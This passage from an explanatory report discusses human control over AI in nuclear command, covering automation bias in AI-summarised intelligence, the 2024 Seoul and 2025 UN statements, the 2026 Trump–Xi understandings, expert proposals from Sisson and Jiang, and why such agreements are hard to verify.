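Shanahan thinks that agreement about launches has drawn attention away from AI's influence on the intelligence that leaders rely on. Reports from Maven, or from a language model that summarises intelligence, may shape what leaders believe long before anyone mentions nuclear weapons, and the leaders may not know that AI played a part. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Political Declaration on military AI asks states to reduce automation bias but does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that an earlier draft included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions.

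Wider agreements have made slow progress. In September 2024 about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul affirmed that humans should keep control where AI is used in nuclear command. Sethi notes that the United States, Britain and France were the only recognised nuclear-weapon states among them. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, and that no nuclear-armed state supported it. Pravda.Ru is a weak source for that vote.

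The 2026 summits produced broader language but fewer details about nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in September, the Chinese government affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". That could apply to early warning as well as launches, but it doesn't define control. The agreements included no means of verification or enforcement. In November the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had again called for keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The American account, carried by The Straits Times, was about major military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

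Trump also met Xi and Vladimir Putin together on that trip. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Trump promised "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi but gave no details.

Experts have suggested more specific rules. In September 2026, the Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* described proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants to allow only people to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same phrase for different levels of automation. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals. Sethi would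 physically separate the launch command from warning and decision-support systems. That would stop a software fault from reaching the missiles directly, but a person could still pass on a false conclusion by telephone.

Agreements to limit nuclear uses of AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because satellites can count silos but can't see what a program does. Lin thinks inspectors on site would do little better, since a government could disguise the purpose of its code. He therefore expects little from such agreements and more from restraint that each state adopts for its own safety. Without a rival's consent, a government can show its leaders the satellite and radar results separately, tell them which conclusions came from software, and rehearse an alarm in which the software is wrong.
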